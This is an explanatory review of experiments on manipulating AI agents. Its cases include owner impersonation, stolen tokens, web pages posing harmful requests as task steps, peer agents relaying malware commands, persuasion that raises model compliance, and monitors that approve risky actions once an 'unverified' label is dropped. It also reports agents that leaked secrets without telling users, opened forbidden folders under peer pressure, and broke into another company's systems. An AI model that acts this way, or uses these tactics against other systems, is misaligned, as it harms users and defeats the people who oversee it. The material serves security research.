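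A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He said an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts and asked the agents to stop obeying messages from those accounts. Both agents suspected a trick and asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account. They accepted a reply from it, saying it was still him, as proof.

The warning was false, so the agents were right not to follow it. But their check could not have shown that it was false, because a thief in control of Andy's account would also have confirmed that he was Andy. The two agents were also reassured by each other's agreement, although both had relied on the same account.

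When the researcher offered other ways to prove his identity, including a photograph, the agents rejected them because he controlled that evidence. The objection was reasonable, but it meant that a genuine owner who had lost both accounts would have had no way to regain the agents' trust. To settle the question, the agents would have needed a contact outside the disputed accounts, arranged before the dispute.

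These cases show that such failures can happen, but they don't establish how common they are. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues note that their set-up did not follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software behind the agents. Those recommendations warn against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly through channels such as Discord.

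### A valid credential in the wrong hands

Checking the account ID does not help if somebody else has the account's token. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed all its agents' tokens soon after it became popular in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers found a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Such a key can be harmless if the database has rules that limit what each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone could read and change its contents.

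The database held about 1.5 million tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account. A thief could post and send messages as that agent, with the reputation it had built up. The platform would correctly find the token valid and attribute the thief's messages to the account. Wiz demonstrated the access but did not report that any attacker had used the tokens. Moltbook closed the last of the gaps just over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

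Visitors could also edit existing posts without using any agent's token. Wiz tested this by changing a post, which still appeared under the original account. Moltbook's record of who had written the post could not reveal the change, because the edit altered only the text. Readers' software could have detected it if the authors had signed their posts with private keys kept outside the site.

The exposure also included thousands of private conversations. In *Lessons from Moltbook* (2026), Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that an impostor can use such messages to imitate a familiar tone and cite shared history. A thief with both the token and the messages could remind another agent of a real agreement. If that agent checked the reminder against a log of earlier conversations, the log would support the thief's story.

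Even when an account has not been stolen, it reveals little about who or what is using it. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an agent or a human had written a post.

Limits on a token can reduce the damage from theft. If it expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, unless the thief can also renew it. If it works for only one service, the thief cannot use it elsewhere. Cancelling a stolen token stops further use but does not reveal which earlier messages came from the thief. Another agent may already have acted on those messages or saved them in its memory.

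## Requests presented as a required step in shared work

A peer with no credentials and no history of helping can still tell an agent that the job won't get finished unless it does a certain thing. This can be persuasive because users rarely list every step of a task. Someone who asks for an event brief does not approve every search, message to a fact-checker and saved draft. The agent has to work out from the task what it may do, and it is usually right. So a harmful request that looks like one more step can seem permitted even though nobody has approved it. In the authenticated delegation that Zhu and colleagues tested, the message at least carried a credential showing a right to approve, but a peer's place in the workflow gives it no such right.

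### Necessary steps and permitted steps

The mistaken reasoning is roughly that the user wants the task done, the task needs this step, and so the user must allow the step. A sender can exploit it by misrepresenting what the task needs. In the event-brief case, a peer might say it cannot finish checking the facts until the brief is public. This dependency is false because the peer can check a date before anyone publishes it. A sender can also describe a real but optional step as compulsory. The last pages in Earn-then-Exploit presented such a step as required, although the agent always had a slower, safe way to finish. An agent can often detect either kind of false claim by rereading its instructions, looking for another way to finish or trying to continue without the step.

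A request is harder to handle when the sender is telling the truth about the step being required. Suppose an agent needs a venue's floor plan for a brief, and the venue will send it only after receiving a $2,000 deposit. The user has not agreed to spend $2,000 and might prefer a brief without the floor plan. An agent that checked only whether the deposit was necessary would pay it.

One small matched comparison of workflow framing comes from a study of agents that use websites.

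### Extra steps on a web page

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source web agents, all running on GPT-4o. They built 500 tasks, such as filling in a survey or applying for a job. Each page also asked for something the user would not want to give, such as a bank card number or access to the camera, and used one of five tactics to get it. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time overall.

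| Tactic | Average success | Range across the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the request as a further step in the task | 76.0% | 73–79% |
| Imitating a trusted or official source | 75.8% | 68–85% |
| Offering a reward | 69.8% | 54–78% |
| Claiming that most people had complied | 65.2% | 60–73% |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43–83% |

The two leading tactics are effectively tied, differing by one success in 500 attempts each. The extra step stands out more for its consistency, since it worked about equally well on all five agents, while urgency worked almost twice as often on one agent as on another. The five averages imply an overall rate of 69.9%, slightly above the 67.5% the paper reports, so gaps of two or three points between tactics mean little.

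The attacks also worked better when the requested action was closer to the user's task. Their success rate averaged about 54% when the action conflicted with the user's request, as when an agent that was only supposed to read product reviews gave out a home address. The rate rose to about 74% when the action looked consistent with the task but went further than the task needed, and to 81% when the action was part of the task and the deception lay elsewhere, such as in a false web address. In those last cases, the agents understood what the task required but didn't notice that they were dealing with an impostor.

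None of these rates shows how often the agents would have complied without any persuasion. Wu and colleagues measured this in a separate test, in which the agents had to register a user for a course. The registration form ended with an unnecessary request, and the researchers changed only the sentence that introduced it:

| How the page introduced the request | Average success |
|---|---|
| As needed to finish registering for the user's course | 78.4% |
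| As optional | 65.0% |
| As needed to register for a different course | 48.4% |
| No introduction | 55.0% |

The agents complied more than half the time when the page gave no reason. Much of the problem is therefore that they fill in whatever fields a form contains. Calling the request necessary raised compliance by 23 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 12 runs per agent, or 60 for each version of the page. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 7 to 40 points.

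A request's relevance to the task had a clearer effect than whether it was described as necessary. Requests described as necessary for the user's course succeeded 30 percentage points more often than those described as necessary for a different course. The gap between "necessary" and "optional" requests was only 13 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Agents carried out the step in 65% of runs even when the page described it as optional. An attacker may therefore gain little by exaggerating how necessary a step is, provided the step is relevant to the task.

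The agents' safety training protected against some requests better than others. The agents handed over highly sensitive data, such as card and identity numbers, in 56.4% of attempts, but granted unneeded permissions in 80.9%. Requests for sensitive data also drew the most refusals. Wu and colleagues suggest that models recognise an open request for secrets more easily than a harmful action that resembles ordinary website use. Clicking "allow" is a normal step in many online tasks, so it is less likely to trigger a refusal.

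When the researchers removed forged official cues, such as the words "official", "government" and "bank", from those pages, the success rate fell by 14.3% on average and by 30.8% for the most affected agent. Before the change, that agent's logs included compliance with government regulations as a reason for obeying. Afterwards, they included a statement that it should not disclose personal information. Zhu and colleagues found no clear effect from wording that claimed authority, but they tested newer models on approvals for specific actions, so the two results do not directly conflict.

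The researchers also copied pages from 26 real websites and added the attacks to them. The attacks' success rate was 12.4% lower than on the purpose-built pages, mainly because the agents got lost or crashed on more complicated layouts. All of these requests came from web pages, which cannot negotiate or hand over work as a peer can.

### A harmful command from a peer

An agent that receives all its work from another agent may find it even harder to tell a required step from an illegitimate one. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models in agents that could run commands on a computer. The researchers tried to get each agent to install malware that would give an attacker control of the machine, and delivered the command by three routes:

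- In the direct attack, the user's own prompt contained the command. Of the 18 models, 17 ran it (94.4%).
- In the document attack, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the attacker had hidden the command. Fifteen models ran it (83.3%).
- In the peer attack, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it. All 18 models did so.

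Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy and that safety mechanisms designed for conversations with people do not protect against peer agents. The figures only weakly support this conclusion. Seventeen models had already complied with the direct request, so only one could show additional trust in a peer. The comparison with the document attack rests on only three models. The percentages also count models rather than attempts, so they do not show whether a model that complied by several routes did so more readily for a peer.

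The attacks differed in application and system prompt as well as route, and either of these other differences could have affected the result. In the two-agent application, only the first agent dealt with the user, and the second worked entirely from what the first one sent. A model that ran the command may have done so because it trusted another agent, or because it treated the command as part of its assigned work, as it would if a user had sent it.

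Separating these explanations would require giving the same model the same command and system prompt, and changing only whether the sender was a user, an agent that assigned its work or an agent of equal standing. Habdank's lunar-habitat experiment came closer to this. GPT-5.6 Luna complied with the same attack text more often when its prompt described the messages as its own assignment than when the prompt described them as coming from a peer. At least in that setting, a peer had less influence than a sender with the authority to assign work.

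### Help in exchange for a secret

A peer can also create a real dependency by controlling something the agent needs. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes trials by AE Studio, a US company, in which nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. The agents held a secret token and had explicit instructions not to share it. To enter a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, they first had to hand over the token and run an unknown setup script.

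Across 181 trials, agents disclosed the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. If the agents could get the forum's solution only by meeting its demand, they were right to believe that this step was required, but their instructions still prohibited disclosing the token.

The 24 agents might have persuaded the coding agents by offering help, by being numerous or simply by asking, so the difference may not be due only to making the token a condition of the solution. TechRadar does not say whether the ordinary forum also demanded the token. If it did not, part of the difference arises because few agents volunteer a secret nobody has requested. A matched comparison would have the same 24 agents make the same request for the token in both versions, but make the solution conditional on receiving it in only one.

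A related result bears more directly on the pressure to finish. The researchers told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that were not threatened. The threat made failure worse for the agents but did not make the script safer or more legitimate. The difference is consistent with agents weighing their instructions against completing the task, although the report does not give the number of runs behind each figure.

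GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials, although a true compliance rate of up to about 6% is statistically compatible with that result. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leakage. TechRadar presents this as a weakness of cheaper models, and AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, adds that open-weight models will always be harder to control. The three models differ in developer, training and size as well as price, so the trials do not show what caused the difference.

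Agents rarely reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token, 8 told their user unprompted, so an operator who relied on such reports would have missed about four in five of the disclosures. All 43 admitted it when the researchers asked directly. Of 117 script runs, agents volunteered 15 and admitted 109 when asked. These totals are higher than the stated rates would produce in 181 trials (about 27 disclosures and 43 script runs), so they presumably include other trials.

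Agents may comply with requests in leftover notes even when the other agents are no longer present. ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) reproduces a post on X about a version in which the coding agents found only such notes. In 49 runs, 59% of the agents signed up to the forum, three posted the token and five ran the script. The account is third-hand and the numbers are small.

### How an approval loses its "unverified" label

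A doubtful claim can become more persuasive as agents pass it along in ordinary work, even if none of them is malicious. For example, a planner may report that an action is authorised but that nobody has verified the authorisation. If a second agent summarises the report and leaves out the caveat, a third agent acting on the summary sees a completed approval step.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how claims of authorisation affect monitors, which are models that approve or refuse actions proposed by other agents. The test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each monitor saw the same action with four different notes: one made no claim of authorisation, one labelled a planner's claim "unverified", one simply stated that the action was authorised, and one called the authorisation verified.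 The table gives approval rates for five of the 11 monitors. For the Llama and Qwen models, these are the average probabilities that the model assigned to approving.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Label removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
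| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without the label, these monitors approved almost as often as when the authorisation was described as verified, so they treated a bare claim of authorisation as proof. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything that mentioned authorisation, even when it was described as unverified.

The increase from removing the label combines two effects. For Qwen2.5-14B, approval rose by 89 points, but the model already approved 75% of the actions when the note contained nothing about authorisation. The bare claim therefore added about 22 points, and the rest came from losing the caution the label had produced. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the bare claim added 59 points.

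Removing the label also removed the planner as the source, so the note changed from one agent's assertion to a statement of fact. In a further test on two existing sets of harmful or unsafe requests, Hu kept a supervisor as the source of the reported authorisation and changed only the authorisation's status. Dropping the status raised the nine monitors' average approval rate from 22.5% to 29.8% on one set and from 62.9% to 73.5% on the other. These increases are much smaller than the largest ones in the table. Naming the source may have preserved some of the monitors' caution, although the requests were also different.

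Ordinary processing often removes the label that marks a claim as unverified. In a check of 60 summaries, the summarising models dropped the label in 10% to 13%. Models that compressed information into short memory notes dropped it in 36% to 90% of cases. If a claim passed through three such notes, each with a 36% chance of losing the label, the claim would still have its label about 26% of the time (0.64³), assuming that each loss is independent and that no later agent restores a lost label.

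Hu then ran the whole chain, with one model summarising the planner's claim, another writing the memory note and a monitor deciding whether to approve the action. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 81% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 57% for Qwen2.5-14B. The monitors had also refused 47% to 100% of a set of safe requests before the chain altered the notes, and none afterwards. The label had made them more likely to refuse any request, so losing it raised approval of safe and risky requests alike.

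With a better summariser, wording about the status survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. A caveat could survive but no longer clearly apply to the authorisation. For example, one note described an action as "authorized and within policy" and then added separately that verification was not available. The chain also made notes shorter and more assertive, which may have contributed to the approvals. When Hu added a clear label back to 15 notes that had lost it, approval fell by only 15 to 27 points and stayed well above its original level.

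Most of the monitors were small or fairly old open models, and the approvals were simulated. A stronger monitor might notice that a note gives no evidence of approval, but it may have to do so without any trace of the original warning in the note.

### Unsupported claims in later work

Once agents have published summaries of an unsupported claim, it can appear to have several sources. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, calls the original support for a claim its evidence root. If three services publish reports based on one unsupported assertion, a reader sees three publishers, but the reports share one evidence root. This can happen even when all three services are genuine and summarise the assertion honestly.

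The experiments used 1,080 research units built around two briefing tasks, and Qwen3-4B, the same small model as Boots's earlier work on appeals to an agreement. One comparison attributed the same number of dependent reports to either several publishers or one. Agents marked unsupported claims as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, which is no clear difference. This result does not show that the model could resist apparent agreement, because it already accepted three-quarters of the claims from a single publisher.

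Letting agents publish their reports also made no measurable difference to how far the damage spread. With or without publication, 40.0% of the agents downstream of the source broke a rule about evidence or permission. Agents in both versions could pass work to one another privately, so false claims could still spread when publication was off. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if publication were the only way to share work.

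Correcting a source helped more when the correction named the later reports that had relied on it. Boots sent corrections to the same share of recipients with and without these names. Naming the reports reduced the invalid decisions that remained after the correction from 14.4% to 8.1%, and raised the number of reports that agents successfully repaired from 16 to 36 of 63. An agent told only that a source is wrong has to work out which of its documents used it, and a summary may no longer mention the source.

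Giving agents a fresh context, without the dialogue from before the correction, was not shown to help. This is plausible if the false claim also remains in published reports, where an agent with no memory of the earlier conversation can read it. Agents also kept requesting actions that the user had not approved, and an external gateway blocked all of these requests. Correcting a venue's capacity does not withdraw a false statement that somebody has approved publication, so Boots recommends checking separately whether agents have recovered from the factual error and from the permission error.

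## Human social engineering and how far the parallel holds

People who commit fraud also rely on a record of good dealings, signs of authority and requests that look like ordinary business. Psychologists have studied such cues since the 1960s, and experiments in 2026 tested whether language models respond to them as people do. Several kinds of persuasion that work on people made models comply more often. But some direct appeals made a model more careful, and one classic technique worked on some models and backfired on others.

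### Small requests and long conversations

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a large one. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post that goes back to the original paper, gives the details. In the first experiment, a caller phoned women in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a consumers' group. Three days later the caller asked them to let five or six men into their home for two hours to count and classify their household products. The share who agreed depended on the first call:

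| What happened in the first call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| The caller asked for help with a survey and put the questions | 52.8% |
| The caller asked for help with a survey but never put the questions | 33.3% |
| The caller described the group and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| There was no first call | 22% |

These shares include everyone the caller approached, although only about two-thirds of the women in the two survey groups agreed to help. Nobody who refused the survey later agreed to the visit, so about 79% of the women who answered the questions must have agreed. Comparing 79% with the control group's 22% would exaggerate the effect, because women who will answer a stranger's questions are probably more obliging in general.

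The better-known second experiment had 112 participants. Researchers asked some of them either to display a 3-inch sign or to add their name to a petition, on the subject of safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked everyone to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden. Fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign and 47% across the other three groups. According to a W. W. Norton textbook, virtually everyone had accepted the small sign, but Macmillan Learning's blogger could not find that figure in the paper.

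The second request came from a stranger, so trust in someone the residents already knew cannot explain the increase. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, attributes the technique's effect to self-perception, in which people who freely do something tend to adopt attitudes that fit what they did. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests* adds that in other situations the first favour may create trust in the person who asked for it. An agent that makes a large payment after several small ones, as in the SEA benchmark, therefore may not have come to trust the recipient.

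Criminals often spend much longer building trust. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of romance-baiting, a scam in which weeks of affectionate messages lead up to a fake investment. Victims first see small gains, and can often withdraw real money, before the scammers press them to invest more. The five correct pages in the Earn-then-Exploit attack served the same purpose. Human scammers need many staff for this work. In one operation of about 300 staff, 87% found targets or built up their trust, while the other 13% extracted the money, managed the operation or did technical work.

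Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the agent's request, compared with 18% for the human's. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

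With so few volunteers, the gap in compliance is about six people. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool for the model and a puzzle game for the human, and the volunteers sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Nobody received the request without the week of chat, so the experiment cannot show how much the acquaintance contributed. The result is evidence that a language model can exploit people's trust, but it does not show whether models are vulnerable to the same treatment.

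### A telephone order from an unknown doctor

People can accept a title as proof of authority without checking it. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment on 22 hospital nurses. A man telephoned each nurse, gave the name of a doctor she did not know, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. He promised to sign the order when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, hospital policy forbade telephone orders of this kind, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the capsules, which contained only sugar, when an observer stopped them.

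The call should have failed all three checks that apply to an agent's messages: the nurses had not established who was calling, the dose contradicted the label, and the rules did not permit the order. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not have given the drug. Asking people how they would respond was therefore as poor a guide to their behavior as asking language models has proved to be.

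Obedience also depended on the setting. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tested a similar order with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult their colleagues, and only 2 of 18 complied. Either change could explain the low compliance, but both gave the nurses a source of information other than the caller.

### Paying an invoice

Business email compromise is a fraud that exploits the routine of paying bills. In a typical case, a criminal breaks into a supplier's email account, or registers an address that looks much like the supplier's, and learns who pays whom and when. Shortly before a real invoice is due, the criminal sends the customer's accounts department new bank details. The clerk is expecting the invoice and has paid this supplier many times, so the criminal needs to do very little persuading. In another version, the criminal poses as the company's chief executive and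 asks for an urgent transfer.

In its report for 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. The figures cover only what victims reported and leave out failed attempts, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate to compare with experiments on agents.

They also cannot show which cue misled the clerk, because the supplier is an old partner, a message from a stolen account passes the login check, and the payment is a normal step in the clerk's job. Separating these cues takes controlled experiments, and several have now been done on language models.

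### Seven persuasion principles

Much research on scams draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a revised list that includes authority, social proof (doing what most people do) and a category that combines commitment, reciprocity and consistency. Cialdini also worked on the largest test of these principles on language models.

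Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. All three models had reasoning switched on. The researchers chose six substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and wrote a pair of prompts for each persuasion principle, one with it and one without. They ran each combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

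| Principle | Example of the difference between the two prompts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking was a sister instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | The prompt added that students commonly look for such methods | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking was a famous scientist instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
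| Scarcity | The system was about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out a related procedure by hand instead of photographing it | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect, 36 percentage points, while the other six principles averaged about 12. Commitment is also the closest to Boots's appeal to an earlier agreement, which also produced a large increase. But in the published example, the control is the bare request, while the persuasive version follows an exchange about chemistry. Some of the 36 points could come from the model having a relevant answer in its context, regardless of who wrote it.

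The small effect of reciprocity is weak evidence about whether help makes a model more compliant, because the user gave the model something in both versions and only the effort differed. Comparing help with no help might have produced a much larger effect, or none.

In the column without persuasion, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% although the models, substances and request were the same throughout, so neutral changes in wording moved the rate as much as the strongest principle did. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they had worded the principle. Individual cases also varied widely. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, changing the stranger to a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on one steroid from 6% to 66%.

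An earlier study by the same group, on the older GPT-4o mini, found an increase of about 40 points. Meincke and colleagues say the effect was smaller in the new study because reasoning models are more resistant and because the earlier request, to insult the user, was easier to grant. The second reason can explain only part of the difference, because the earlier study also asked for instructions for making a drug, and compliance with that request rose from 38.5% to 76.5% (Schneier, 2025, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*). The drug was lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, so this comparison is not exact either.

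All of these conversations were between a model and a single user who wanted information. They did not test whether an agent would take an unauthorised action for a peer.

### A large request before a small one

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order of foot-in-the-door. Someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then makes a smaller one. In the original field experiment, which Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a much smaller average effect. One estimated an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a rate of 16.7% to only about 23%.

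In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the technique on nine models. Each of the 60 small requests asked for the model's opinion on which real institution of a given kind most deserved a particular criticism. The large version asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In another condition, the model answered a harmless factual question on the same topic before receiving the small request. The table gives the share of small requests that each model granted.

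| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
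| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three, though the small changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when Jordan asked directly, but the technique raised one model's rate by 36.5 percentage points and lowered the other's by 23. The technique's effect on people, or even on another model, did not predict whether it would raise or lower a model's compliance.

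To test whether the retreat itself mattered, Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied more after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points. For Opus 5, the unrelated refusal accounted for 16.8 points of the 36.5-point gain, so nearly half of the gain did not come from a concession. The unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance on five models.

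The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, by about 18 points on average. This counts against any general claim that a cooperative history makes models more compliant. But in TACT-Bench a legitimate earlier task raised failure rates on all six assistants, and in Meincke's study an earlier answer raised compliance most of all. One explanation, which Jordan's experiment does not test, is that a neutral factual answer may lead a model to respond cautiously to a request for criticism, while a chemistry answer may lead it to provide more chemistry.

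The type of output requested mattered more than the order of the requests. The gains disappeared when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance with these requests fell by 13.3 points after it had refused a larger one. Jordan then took 265 requests for usable content that the models had refused at least some of the time and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten versions on every attempt. These requests came from outside the most harmful category, so the result does not mean that rephrasing gets models to produce dangerous material.

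### Teammates who argue and teammates who change course

Persuasion from peers can reduce rule-breaking. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an experiment at Check Point, a security company, with one unnamed frontier model. The agent worked on a finance team and had to complete a report. The file it needed was in a folder it had been instructed not to open, so the correct course was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from 10 scripted teammates.

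Without any pressure, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. Three kinds of direct appeal made it do so less often:

- When teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and said that several of them had already read the file, the rate was 11%.
- When they argued that the cost of blocked work outweighed the cost of a brief look, it was 9%.
- When a teammate that had helped earlier asked for a favour in return, it was 17%.

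The last result conflicts with the human norm of returning favours and with the increase that Meincke and colleagues found for reciprocity. It also contrasts with Boots's result, though a promise to do joint work is not the same as a debt.

In another series, the teammates first announced that they would obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when nobody changed course, 74% when four teammates did and 98% when eight did. In an earlier version, a single change of course raised the rate from 33% to 48%.

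Laurmaa compares this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. He suggests that a teammate's change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while pressure is easier to recognise when a teammate argues for breaking the rule from the start. The agent's explanations offer some support for this, though it gave none in about 90% of the violations. When it did explain, it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted, and it may have taken its teammates' reversals as confirmation. If so, it was drawing a poor inference from evidence more than conforming for its own sake.

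The experiment covers one model and one rule, and Check Point sells controls for the problem it describes. Laurmaa's team also tuned the task so that the agent started undecided, which makes any influence easier to detect and probably larger than on a task where the model rarely breaks the rule. Direct requests also do not always backfire. In the AE Studio trials, agents gave up a secret token more often on a forum where 24 peers demanded it.

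Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one message, an agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as grounds for continuing. In Check Point's experiment, by contrast, the agent never mentioned a teammate's behaviour in more than 400 violations that followed a change of course, so an investigator reading only its log would have found no sign of the influence.

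### An audit estimate under pressure

Auditing offers a closer comparison with people, and researchers have studied how pressure affects auditors' professional judgement for decades. In an experiment by Alan Lord and Todd DeZoort, auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance when a superior told them to, but pressure from peers made no significant difference.

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave models the role of a senior associate on an audit team. The models had a defined job but no tools, so they were not full agents. In one case, a client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, and the audit team expected about $1,950,000. The model made its own estimate, and then somebody told it, without evidence, that the figure was too high or too low. Wang measured how far the estimate moved as a percentage of the gap between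 the client's figure and the team's, here $1.1 million. The study covered 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5.

The engagement partner, who leads the audit, shifted the average estimate significantly in 9 of the 12 settings. A colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in 7, though only 3 of the colleague's shifts remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effect could be large. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the partner's unsupported objection moved the estimate about 24 points more than a neutral request to confirm it, a difference of roughly $265,000 in the example.

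The client's chief financial officer had much less influence. A lower estimate would have suited the client, but when he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did not lower it in any trial. Because the outside reviewer moved the models about as much as the colleague did, Wang concludes that influence depended on having no stake in the outcome rather than on belonging to the same firm. This suggests that a dishonest peer would do better to pose as a neutral reviewer than as a party to the deal.

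Some of the objections came with a personal inducement. The partner said the model was the front runner for promotion, or the CFO praised the model's work and mentioned a job opening at the client. These hints never made a model give way more. Compared with a message of similar length containing an irrelevant remark, they reduced movement towards the speaker's view by 5.8 points on average (about $64,000 in the example). The share of replies that referred the matter to someone senior rose by 41 percentage points, and the share that mentioned a threat to independence or something similar rose by 59.

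Both hints contained praise, which may explain part of the reduction. An earlier filler message in which the partner approved of the files also made the models resist more. Compared with that message, the inducement had a significant effect in only 4 settings. The increases in referrals and in naming the threat are harder to explain by length or padding.

Wang did not run the same test on people, and the research on people is mixed, so the results don't establish that models resist what corrupts human auditors. In one study, auditors with career concerns became more conservative about important clients. A hint about promotion is also no incentive for a model, which has no career, although the models' responses plainly reflected what such a hint would mean for a person.

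### Imitation, helpfulness and the pattern in the context

Meincke and colleagues think training is the most plausible reason for the resemblance. Models learn from human text in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may also teach the models to give in to social pressure.

If models were only imitating human text, they should mostly respond in the same direction as people. They did in Meincke's study, where all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, 19 of them statistically significant. The door-in-the-face results are much harder to explain this way. The nine models probably learned from broadly similar text, yet the technique worked on some and backfired on others, even among Anthropic's models. The difference between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 more likely comes from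 how Anthropic built and trained each model.

Human text also includes what people say they should do. An audit model trained on both accounts of auditors giving in to clients and the profession's independence rules could imitate either. Imitation can therefore explain both yielding and resistance after the fact, so this explanation is testable only if someone specifies in advance which texts the model will follow.

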